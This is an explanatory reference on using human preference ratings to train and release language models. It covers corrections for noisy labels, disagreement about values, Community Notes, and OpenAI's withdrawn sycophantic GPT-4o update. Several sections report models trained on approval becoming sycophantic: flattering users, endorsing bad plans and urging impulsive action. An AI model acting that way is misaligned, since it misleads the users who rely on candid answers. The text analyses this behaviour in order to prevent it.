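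An older method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it: (1 − e) × L(recorded) + e × L(reversed). *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) explains that this version is biased. In the earlier example, flips turned a true preference of 70% into 62%. With plenty of data, ordinary DPO learns 62%, conservative DPO learns 57%, and the robust version recovers 70%. Although conservative DPO doesn't undo the flips, it can still help keep a model from becoming overconfident about single labels.

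The robust version depends on a good estimate of e. If the true error rate is 20% but the developer assumes 30%, the correction overshoots and the model learns 80%. Dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies chance variation in the labels, and the formula is undefined when e is 50%, where the labels contain no information.

Assuming a single flip rate for every pair is also unrealistic, since raters make more mistakes on difficult pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticises conservative DPO for this assumption and proposes a loss in which the flip rate depends on the pair. This is closer to how raters behave, but the developer has to estimate many rates instead of one.

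The robust loss can do harm when labellers share a bias. Suppose 60% of the labels favour agreeing with a false belief, and the developer wrongly assumes that random errors flipped 20% of the labels and hid a stronger preference. The loss then corrects the 60% to 67%, which raises the reward gap from 0.405 to 0.693. At a pressure of 5, the model agrees with false beliefs 93% of the time instead of 76%. Reducing the pressure would offset this, but it would also weaken the effect of everything useful in the labels.

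### Weighting raters and comparisons

Other methods try to find the unreliable labels and learn less from them. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, by Huang and colleagues, estimates each rater's reliability by comparing the raters' votes. It then infers the most likely true preference for each pair and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. It leaves ties out when it measures consensus, because a tie may reflect uncertainty rather than disagreement.

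Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks. The approach should work well when some raters are careless and the careful ones agree, but badly when the careful ones are in the minority.

Suppose five raters judge pairs in which the more confident answer is correct half the time. Four always choose the confident answer, and the fifth checks the facts and always chooses the correct one. The fifth rater agrees with the majority on only half the pairs, which is the rate expected from random choice. A method that weights raters by how often they agree with the majority will give the first four high weight and the only accurate rater almost none.

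A rater's consistency over time is no better a guide to shared bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting each rater's labels by a combined score for consistency on repeated questions, reworded questions and reversed answers. This could reduce the influence of people who click at random, but raters who believe the Great Wall myth would get a high score for repeating their mistake.

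*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a weight to each comparison instead of each rater. If the model thinks a recorded choice had probability p, the method replaces it with:

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

A weight of 1 means the label is reliable, 0.5 means it carries no information, and 0 means it is reversed. Suppose the model gives England a 12% chance of beating Spain, but the rater chose England. With a weight of 1, the rater's choice is surprising because the model gives it a probability of only 12%. With a weight of 0, the method assumes the rater meant Spain, and the probability of the recorded label becomes 88%.

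The method has a separate weight for every comparison, so it could treat any unexpected label as an error. To prevent this, it assumes that most comparisons are reliable and looks for a minority that doesn't fit. If most of the labels contain the same bias, the method will treat the accurate ones as errors.

The method by Pan and colleagues has a similar weakness. They acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a regular pattern that looks like good data. The method compares each label with those on similar answers and ignores the labels that fit worst. In a test with artificially flipped labels, it cut the reward model's mean squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. A language model trained on the rewards benefited less, with its score on one safety benchmark rising from 0.727 to 0.745.

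### What it takes to detect a shared bias

These methods all miss a bias that raters share because they look only at the labels. Suppose raters at one company choose the answer that agrees with the user in 60% of cases because those answers really are kinder and just as accurate. Raters at another company do the same because they don't notice the errors. If the two sets of labels are identical, any method that uses only labels must treat them identically, however it weights them. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs some other evidence about which answers are right.

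Even a modest number of known answers can help developers correct for errors in the labels. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined verdicts from dozens of AI judges on pairs with known answers, and used half of the pairs to learn each judge's biases. In theory, a judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse the first judge's verdicts, but the developer needs the known answers to tell which verdicts to reverse. On one benchmark, using all 174 judges instead of the five most accurate cut the prediction loss from 0.013 to 0.006. Li tested models, not people, but the logic also applies to human raters whose errors follow a stable pattern.

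*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the training data for reward models to suit a particular target dataset. This could favour less biased sources if the target's labels have been carefully checked, but if the same raters also labelled the target, it could favour sources that share their mistakes.

For a bias the developer has already identified, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.405 cancels the gap exactly, and the model still agrees 30% of the time after training. They prove that this method keeps the model closer to the result of ordinary training than any other way of stopping agreement from rising. They did not test it, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

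The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model under pressure may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by accepting a false premise without comment. The size of the penalty also has to be accurate. Suppose a developer collects 400 pairs with known answers, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of them. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the true rate could be from 55% to 65%. At a pressure of 5, a penalty of 0.405 could leave the model agreeing with false beliefs from about 14% to 54% of the time. The developer should therefore test the trained model on new prompts that contain false beliefs, and adjust the penalty if it agrees too often.

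## Deciding what to do when people disagree about values

The methods in the previous section are meant to recover a correct label from faulty ones. When raters disagree about abortion or gun control, there may be no correct label, and the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

### Telling disagreement from error

Suppose raters compare two answers about how strictly to limit a teenager's screen time, and 60% prefer answer A to answer B. Everyone might find the choice close and pick A 60% of the time, in which case any two raters would agree 52% of the time. Or two-thirds of the raters might have no children and pick A 80% of the time, while the rest are parents and pick A 20% of the time. A still gets 60% overall, but two raters from the same group agree 68% of the time, while a parent and a non-parent agree only 32% of the time.

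If most parents still prefer B when they judge the pair again two weeks later, the gap is not noise. The groups might still be reading the question differently, or members of one group might share a false belief. The developer can test for a false belief by giving everyone the same facts and repeating the question. If the gap remains, it is probably about values, though people may also disagree about which facts to trust.

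A majority label hides disagreement among raters. Suppose a comment mocks deaf people, and one of the five raters is deaf. She calls it offensive and the other four don't, so the dataset records "not offensive". By using that label, the developer has decided that her view should count for no more than anyone else's, which might be defensible but was probably never discussed.

A statistician would call this rater biased because her label is far from the average. Fleisig (2026), in *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations*, warns against confusing this statistical bias with prejudice. A rater from the affected community may understand the comment better than the others do, in which case the average label is the prejudiced one.

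Fleisig also trained a model to find such cases. It identifies the group that a text is about and predicts how members of that group would rate its offensiveness. Its predictions of the group's average rating were off by 0.59 points on average, compared with 0.76 for a baseline. The error was larger on texts that the group found at least somewhat offensive, which matter most here, at 0.80 points compared with the baseline's 0.96. Fleisig recommends using the predictions to decide where to collect more ratings from the group, not as a substitute for asking its members.

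### How the counting rule picks the winner

Suppose 60 people prefer answer A and 40 strongly prefer answer B. They all score A, B, and a third answer, C, from 0 to 10. C presents both views.

| Answer | Average from the 60 | Average from the 40 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 5.0 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Majority vote picks A, which beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The highest average score picks B. A rule that requires an average of at least 5 from each group picks C, and without C it would pick nothing.

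Each rule has a weakness. Majority vote ignores how strongly the 40 people feel. Averaging assumes a 10 means the same to everyone, and it rewards exaggeration. If the 60 people gave A a 10 and B a 0, A would beat B 6.8 to 4.0. The third rule lets either group block an answer, and someone has to decide who belongs to which group.

### One reward, several rewards or personalisation

Most developers train on a single reward that combines everyone's choices. This is cheap, gives each judgment the same weight, and leaves only one model to test. But training can magnify a 60–40 split in favour of A over B. If a model gave A and B equally often before training, the optimisation pressure of 5 from the earlier example would make it give A about 88% of the time.

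A reward model can instead keep the groups' views separate. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, several of whom work at X, suggest predicting how different kinds of users would rate an answer and then combining the predictions. For answer A, such a model would predict 7 from one group and 2 from the other, so the developer could see the conflict. The developer would still need a rule for combining the two numbers, and the model might wrongly treat everyone in a group as having the same opinion.

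Personalisation avoids the choice by giving A to the 60 people and B to the 40, for an average score of 8.2. Few alternatives would do better for matters of taste, such as tone. But personalisation can't settle whether to hide a comment that everyone would otherwise see. On political questions, it could also leave people with opposing views relying on different accounts of the same dispute. For this reason, Stray, Yang and colleagues prefer a source that people on all sides trust (*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 2026).

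### Approval from both sides on 20 political issues

The idea behind their study comes from *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025). Stray proposes that a model should answer a controversial question in the way that both sides approve of equally, with that shared approval as high as possible. Stray compares this to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which the parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views fairly, even though they disagree with each other.

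To apply the rule, a researcher first discards any answer if another answer gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The researcher then picks the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

Stray and colleagues tested this on 20 contested US issues, including abortion, gun control and student debt. They used a standard survey question to define the two sides of each issue, since people who are conservative on one issue are often liberal on another. For each issue, they took ten prompts ranging from neutral to strongly partisan from Reddit posts. Five language models answered each prompt as usual. GPT‑5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one with a paragraph from each side.

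The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person gave their own position on four randomly chosen issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model wrote it. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". Scores run from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

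| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The scale's midpoint is 0.5 and "agree" is 0.75, so a score of 0.60 means lukewarm approval on average, not that 60% of people approved. A minority could still have strongly disapproved.

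The balanced answer came closest to the ideal on 12 of the 20 issues. People scored it lower than an answer that took their own side, but by less than 10% on average. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for the conservative side on abortion and 14% for the liberal side on cutting police budgets. Some people who disliked the balanced answers complained of false balance. The two sides rated Grok's default answers almost equally, but neither liked them much, so equal approval isn't enough.

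The results for single issues are less certain than the averages. Each kind of answer got about 186 readings per issue, or 93 from each side if the sides were equally large. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides has a margin of error of about 0.09. Chance could easily change which kind of answer has the smallest gap on a given issue.

The rule also has problems that a larger study would not fix. Someone must decide which positions count as sides. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests dividing the population by the number of sides and representing any like-minded group at least as large as the result. With 1,000 people and four sides, a group would need 250 members to qualify, and the people most affected by a policy could easily be fewer than that.

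Equal approval can also reward a side for scoring harshly. Suppose answer A scores 0.70 with the first side and 0.30 with the second, while answer B scores 0.35 with both. The rule picks B, even if the second side gave low scores only because it distrusts AI. This didn't happen on average in the study, but raters who knew their scores would determine the model's answers would have a reason to score harshly.

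Critics of formal equality also object that treating two sides alike preserves existing differences in power. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small group as much influence as a large one, that favouring the weaker side would drive others away, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. The first reply answers the objection for small groups that lack power, but some small groups, such as wealthy taxpayers, are powerful.

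An answer can still be false even if both sides approve of it. Stray and colleagues expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. They chose policy questions, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

### Community Notes

On X, ratings from users already decide what everyone sees. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly if its score passes a threshold. The score comes from a model that predicts each rating:

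rating = μ + user's leniency + note's helpfulness + user's viewpoint × note's slant

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The algorithm estimates the other terms from past ratings. Raters don't report their politics, but in practice the viewpoint term closely matches the left–right divide. Only the helpfulness term counts towards the score.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning users rate two notes. All the left-leaning users find the first note helpful, and none of the right-leaning ones do. The second note averages 0.8 with each group. Both notes therefore average 0.8 overall. If μ is 0.5, leniency is zero, and the two viewpoints are −1 and 1, the first note gets a slant of −0.5 and a helpfulness of 0. The second gets a slant of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.25, X would show only the second. (The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero,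 which lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.)

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested how notes written by a language model fare under this system. From November 2025 to January 2026, their program posted 1,614 notes, labelled as AI-written, on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 users.

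| Users' viewpoint | Found AI-written notes helpful | Found human-written notes helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Yet X showed only 13.1% of the AI-written notes, compared with 18.0% of the human-written ones. Timing probably explains much of the difference. X lets AI writers respond to a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes usually appeared later. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human-written notes. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, X showed 21.6% of the AI-written notes and 22.8% of the human-written ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

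The AI-written notes' advantage in ratings also shrinks when the same people judge both notes. Users gave the two notes the same rating in 71% of those comparisons and preferred the AI-written note in 54.4% of the rest. The evidence supports the claim that AI-written notes can win approval across political lines, but not that they are much better than human-written ones.

Ratings also fell slightly as notes aged. Li and Bakker's estimates imply that the average rating of a human-written note was about 0.03 lower a day after it appeared than an hour after, and that of an AI-written note about 0.02 lower. These small drops may reflect who rates notes late more than anyone changing their mind. Even so, a note near the threshold for being shown could appear or disappear as ratings arrive, and X labels visible notes "Currently Rated Helpful".

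The ratings measure whether people with different views find a note helpful, but not whether it is accurate. Li and Bakker found that the AI-written notes cited somewhat more reliable sources, but didn't check whether the notes were correct. Li and colleagues, who propose training models on these ratings, warn that this could produce persuasive but false notes, much as training for approval did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They also expect models to drift towards bland notes that offend nobody.

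Letting ratings decide whether a note is published is easier to defend than letting them decide in many other settings. A note adds information to a post without removing the post, and later ratings can reverse a mistake. The system also leaves most notes unpublished, so its usual error is to withhold a correction that would have helped.

### Written principles from public input

People can help write the rules a model should follow instead of rating individual answers. Supporters point out that anyone can read and challenge a written rule, which is much harder with a reward model. But vague rules attract the most support. Nearly everyone can endorse "be fair", for example, while expecting different answers about affirmative action.

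In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers, and trained an experimental model on it. In 2024, the company added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Participants had a direct say in the experimental model's rules, but the organisers screened their proposals, and Anthropic decided what to carry over to its commercial models.

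The public had less direct influence in OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment work. Participants ranked answers instead of writing principles. OpenAI chose which of the participants' disagreements with its written rules to turn into proposals, and which proposals to adopt.

### When public judgment should bind

So far, this reference has mostly treated human judgments as evidence, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. On questions of value, people may also have a right to decide. Stray argues for equal approval because people with opposing views have equal dignity, not because their views are equally good. Similarly, Li and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, regardless of who writes them. They would let language models write notes but leave the rating to people.

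On this view, a public panel can decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion without knowing more about abortion than the company's staff. If the panel doesn't decide, the staff will, and their technical knowledge gives them no special authority over a moral dispute among millions of users.

The argument doesn't apply to a drug dosage, where a widely shared mistake could kill someone. Many questions combine judgments about facts and values. When a user asks for help with an extreme fast, doctors can estimate the danger, but their medical training doesn't settle how far a chatbot should respect an adult's choice to take the risk. A developer could ask doctors for the estimate, then have a panel read it and decide on the rule.

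To deserve that authority, a panel should include the people who will live with its decision. A thousand Americans can't speak for users in India. Members also need to know that they are making a rule. Fleisig describes an experiment in which people judging the same material were less likely to say that someone had broken a rule than to say that the relevant facts were present. The people in the political neutrality study rated answers for research, so a company shouldn't treat their ratings as votes on how its model must behave.

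The company should also commit to a decision rule before it sees the result. For example, it could promise that its AI will present both sides of the abortion debate by default if at least 55% of the people on each side support this. If 66% of one side and 58% of the other support it, the company must adopt the policy, even if its staff would prefer another. If support on the second side is 48%, the proposal fails, even if a large majority of the whole panel supports it.

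Some limits are still necessary, because a majority could vote to deny a minority ordinary help or respect. Even a rule that requires approval from both sides offers little protection to a group too small to count as a side. A company can therefore reserve the right to reject illegal, dangerous or discriminatory proposals and treat the rest as binding, provided it publishes those grounds in advance. If it can reject any proposal for any reason, the public's judgments are advisory, even if it adopts all of them.

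## Using ratings to decide whether to release a model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update because it flattered people. Users had liked the update in tests, but some of the company's expert testers had found it slightly off. Once released, it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI then published an unusually detailed account of how it had decided to release the update.

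### How the update reached users

OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines the promising ones into a single update. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

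For example, suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer 0.30 less reward than a candid one, and each of two new signals gives it 0.16 more. With only one new signal added, the candid answer still leads by 0.14. With both added, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training starts to favour it. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, covered maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests checked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do. Expert testers talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers, and how they used the model.

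The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction against it, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes in criticising the launch. The only evidence against the update was the testers' impression, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.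 Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but the test reports described it as a matter of tone. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a concern specific enough to test before the launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

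OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Approval counted twice

OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight in training, then made a second mistake by relying on users' approval to judge whether the training had worked. People who give flattering answers a thumbs up will probably also like a flattering model in an A/B test, so the test was poorly suited to catching the first mistake.

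Suppose users give a thumbs up to 80% of the flattering answers they rate and 70% of the candid ones. If training raises the share of flattering answers from 20% to 60%, approval rises from 72% to 76%, even though no answer has become more useful. A developer who trained the model on those ratings might mistake the 4-point gain for independent evidence that the model had improved.

If a developer corrects only the training, flattery from other causes, such as the way a model uses its memory of a user, could still affect the release decision. A release test for sycophancy could catch flattery whatever its cause, so it seems more valuable than correcting the training, although a developer has little reason not to do both.

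Users' approval had shaped GPT‑4o well before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI had trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LMArena, the public voting site. Some employees warned that overusing such data could make the model unsafe.

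When approval jumps but ability barely changes, a developer should find out what else users are responding to. They might like a clearer style, which is a real improvement, or they might like being flattered. An A/B test that records only which version people prefer doesn't show which of these is the reason.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be an especially poor signal. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that people press thumbs down in frustration but wonders who regularly presses thumbs up. If those people tend to enjoy praise, a reward based on their ratings will favour praise, even if most users prefer candid answers.

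### What an A/B test measures and misses

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the new or current version of a model, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the model. But the test measures only the outcomes the developer records while it runs, and it usually shows only the average effect across users.

OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the day after the rollback began. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may rate the answer highly, then discover six months later, after the test has ended, that the plan was hopeless.

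A developer can count return visits as well as ratings, but return visits don't show why people came back. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily if they had the April update. OpenAI says that people return because ChatGPT is useful, but they might also return because they have come to depend on it. In joint research with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation, and lonely people may use it more. Still, the finding is a good reason not to count extra use as a benefit without other evidence.

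Some people in the industry thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose to keep users coming back. Lambert disagrees, saying the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about retention. The later newspaper reports complicate his claim, because they describe product managers following daily use closely. But a company can release a flattering model without intending to if its managers choose the version that scores best on return visits.

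Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After GPT‑5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 10,000 users, that would be seven people. If an update doubled the number to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance, and its effect on the average rating would be too small to notice. A test would need about 34,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

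OpenAI has enough users for such a test, but someone has to look for these cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 the company was searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

An A/B test can miss gradual change too, because it usually compares an update with the version just before it. Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of its answers, and each of five updates adds 4 percentage points. No single comparison looks alarming, but after the fifth update the model flatters users in 30% of its answers. To notice this, the developer needs a fixed limit or an older version to compare against. A developer that judged the April update only against the March version would have been using a model that was already too sycophantic as its standard.

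After the launch, OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, hated the version that people had liked in the A/B test. Lambert says the update may have been a better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, the A/B test measured average approval correctly, but average approval was the wrong basis for releasing the model, since many people use it for personal advice.

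### Letting a few warnings delay a release

One remedy is to let a few expert testers delay a release but not approve one. For example, warnings from any two of ten testers might pause a launch for a week while the developer investigates. Even if all ten liked the model, it would still have to pass every other test.

The asymmetry makes sense because one conversation can prove that a fault exists, but even many good conversations can't rule it out. If a tester sees the model praise someone's plan to stop taking their medication, the developer has something to fix. If the tester has 100 conversations without seeing a fault, it could still occur in as many as about 3% of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable.

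Testers can also notice things that no one thought to measure. In April 2025, only their impressions pointed to the problem during the release process. Lambert thinks researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that many good scores can make them forget what the scores leave out. A rule made in advance would give testers' impressions some weight when everyone else wants to launch.

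There are serious objections to delaying a release because testers find the model odd. Lambert also says that odd-feeling models are common and that it is often hard to tell what is wrong with them, so testers will raise many false alarms. They may dislike a change that most users would welcome, such as a less formal tone. A delay also withholds the update's improvements, possibly including safety improvements. And a company can reverse a software update quickly, so it might do better to release it to everyone and watch what happens.

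The last objection is weaker than it looks, because quick reversal helps only with faults that people recognise quickly. OpenAI reversed the April update quickly because the flattery was conspicuous enough for users to mock it. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI then went back to the March version, whose milder sycophancy had not prompted a rollback.

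How often false alarms block a sound update depends on how many objections the rule requires. Suppose ten testers each independently object to 10% of sound updates, 20% of updates with a subtle fault, and 50% of updates with an obvious one.

| Warnings needed for a delay | Sound updates delayed | Updates with an obvious fault delayed | Updates with a subtle fault delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99.9% | 89% |
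| 2 | 26% | 99% | 62% |
| 3 | 7% | 95% | 32% |

If one warning is enough to delay a release, most sound updates are late, and staff will soon look for ways around the rule. Requiring three warnings rarely delays a sound update but misses two-thirds of the subtle faults, the ones other tests are also most likely to miss.

Suppose the company prepares 20 updates a year, two of which have subtle faults, and it requires two warnings before delaying an update. It would delay about five sound updates by a week each and catch one or sometimes both of the faulty ones, an average of about four needless delays for each faulty update caught. The rule is worth having if a bad launch does more damage than four one-week delays. That seems likely for a personality update to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. It is less clear for an update that fixes a serious security flaw, so the company might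 exempt such updates.

Only about one delay in five would involve a faulty update, so a warning should lead to an investigation rather than cancel the release. Staff need to know this rate in advance. Otherwise, after four false alarms in a row, they may decide the testers are unreliable and ignore the next warning.

These figures assume that testers reach their verdicts independently. If all ten talked to one another and always agreed, they would perform like a single tester, delaying 10% of sound updates and catching only 20% of subtle faults. Each tester should record a verdict before discussing the update with the others, including in a channel like the one OpenAI's employees described.

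The rule also has to limit what counts as a warning. According to Low's reprint, employees asked OpenAI to postpone GPT‑5.2 in December 2025 so that the company could improve it, and executives overruled them. Almost any model would benefit from more work, so that request alone should not trigger a delay. A tester should have to describe a behaviour that might harm or mislead users and, if possible, give an example. "It feels off" can be enough at first, if the tester then spends some of the week trying to find out why.

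Suppose two testers suspect that an update endorses bad ideas more readily than the current model. They write 200 prompts in which a user proposes a plan with a serious flaw, and both models answer each one. Raters who don't know which model wrote which answer judge whether each answer endorses the plan. The testers don't ask the raters which answer they prefer, because raters might prefer the flattering one.

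If the current model endorses 12% of the plans and the update endorses 31%, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the developer should fix the update before releasing it. If the update endorses 14%, the test shows no clear problem, although the true increase could still be as large as about 9 percentage points. Before the test, the developer should decide how large an increase it will accept and choose enough prompts to detect an increase of that size.

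### What developers do now

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, write clearer release notes and, in some cases, let users who volunteer to give feedback try a model early. The promise to block launches comes close to the asymmetric rule, but OpenAI did not say how many warnings would stop a launch or who could overrule them.

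Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. For GPT‑5, OpenAI measured sycophancy both on fixed prompts and in real conversations during early A/B tests. In the real conversations, sycophancy was less common with GPT‑5 than with GPT‑4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures are preliminary and come from OpenAI, but they show that an A/B test can measure a model's behaviour as well as its popularity.

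OpenAI has also used experts to help design tests in advance. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. For the same update, OpenAI created new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and had language models grade the answers. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that more than 80 licensed experts have since helped shape another test, which includes everyday conversations about relationships and stress, where too much agreement can reinforce a mistaken belief.

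This lets a developer apply the experts' judgment to thousands of answers without asking them each time. But the automated grader has to match the experts, and they may often disagree with one another, as the clinicians in OpenAI's earlier review did. The tests also cover only what the experts thought to include, so they can't replace people who talk to each new model.

A lower score does not always stop a release. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT‑5.1 system card that the non-reasoning version scored slightly worse than the October 2025 model on mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August one. It also checked how often undesired answers appeared during A/B tests. A small decline may be acceptable if it could be due to chance or if other things improved, but repeated small declines could add up, as small increases in flattery can.

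OpenAI still relies on user feedback. In December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave reaching the top of LMArena as an example of the goal, according to the report that Low reprints. The company said it had changed its training to keep such signals from becoming too powerful and that it balanced them with expert review and extensive testing. It did not say how much weight each receives, so outsiders can't judge how much influence users' approval now has.

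OpenAI has sometimes acted against users' wishes, too. When it replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT‑4o in February 2026, citing declining use. At that point 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. An average approval score would have been little help in weighing one user's claim that GPT‑4o talked him out of suicide against the claims of other users' families, who blamed it for deaths.

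## Deciding which role a set of judgments may have

In the GPT‑4o update, users' approval helped train the model and then counted heavily in favour of releasing it. A developer is less likely to repeat that mistake if it decides what role a set of judgments may have before it uses them. The procedure below is a proposal based on the evidence so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are starting points.

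### Seven questions, in order

1. Do raters understand the criterion alike? If interviews or a pilot show that they don't, the developer should rewrite the question and collect new judgments. Later checks mean little until this is fixed.
2. Is agreement good enough for the decision? Settling the label on one item takes much closer agreement than comparing two models over a thousand items.
3. Do raters repeat their judgments? If not, the developer can average more judgments or drop the kinds of item on which people seem to guess.
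4. Do the errors lean one way? Pairs with known answers can show whether raters favour long, confident or flattering answers.
5. Is there an outside check, such as a source document, a test or a later outcome?
6. How strong is the optimisation pressure? A lean that hardly matters in a survey can take over a heavily trained model.
7. Can the developer reverse the decision? A company can withdraw a chatbot update in a day, but it can't recall model weights that other people have downloaded.

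The same labels can be good enough for one purpose and too noisy for another, so customary cut-offs for kappa don't settle how much agreement is enough. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a social chatbot, describes an experiment in which three people judged each pair of answers. The researchers trained one reward model on a single randomly chosen label per pair and another only on pairs with unanimous labels. On unanimous test pairs, accuracy rose from 67.1% before training to 72.5% for the single-label model and 72.9% for the unanimous-label model. On test pairs with single labels, it rose from 59.1% to only 60.7% and 60.6%, respectively.

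The single labels were therefore good enough for training but too noisy to show that it had worked. The unanimous pairs were probably easier, so neither model would do as well on ordinary pairs. The report warns that tasks requiring factual precision may need closer agreement.

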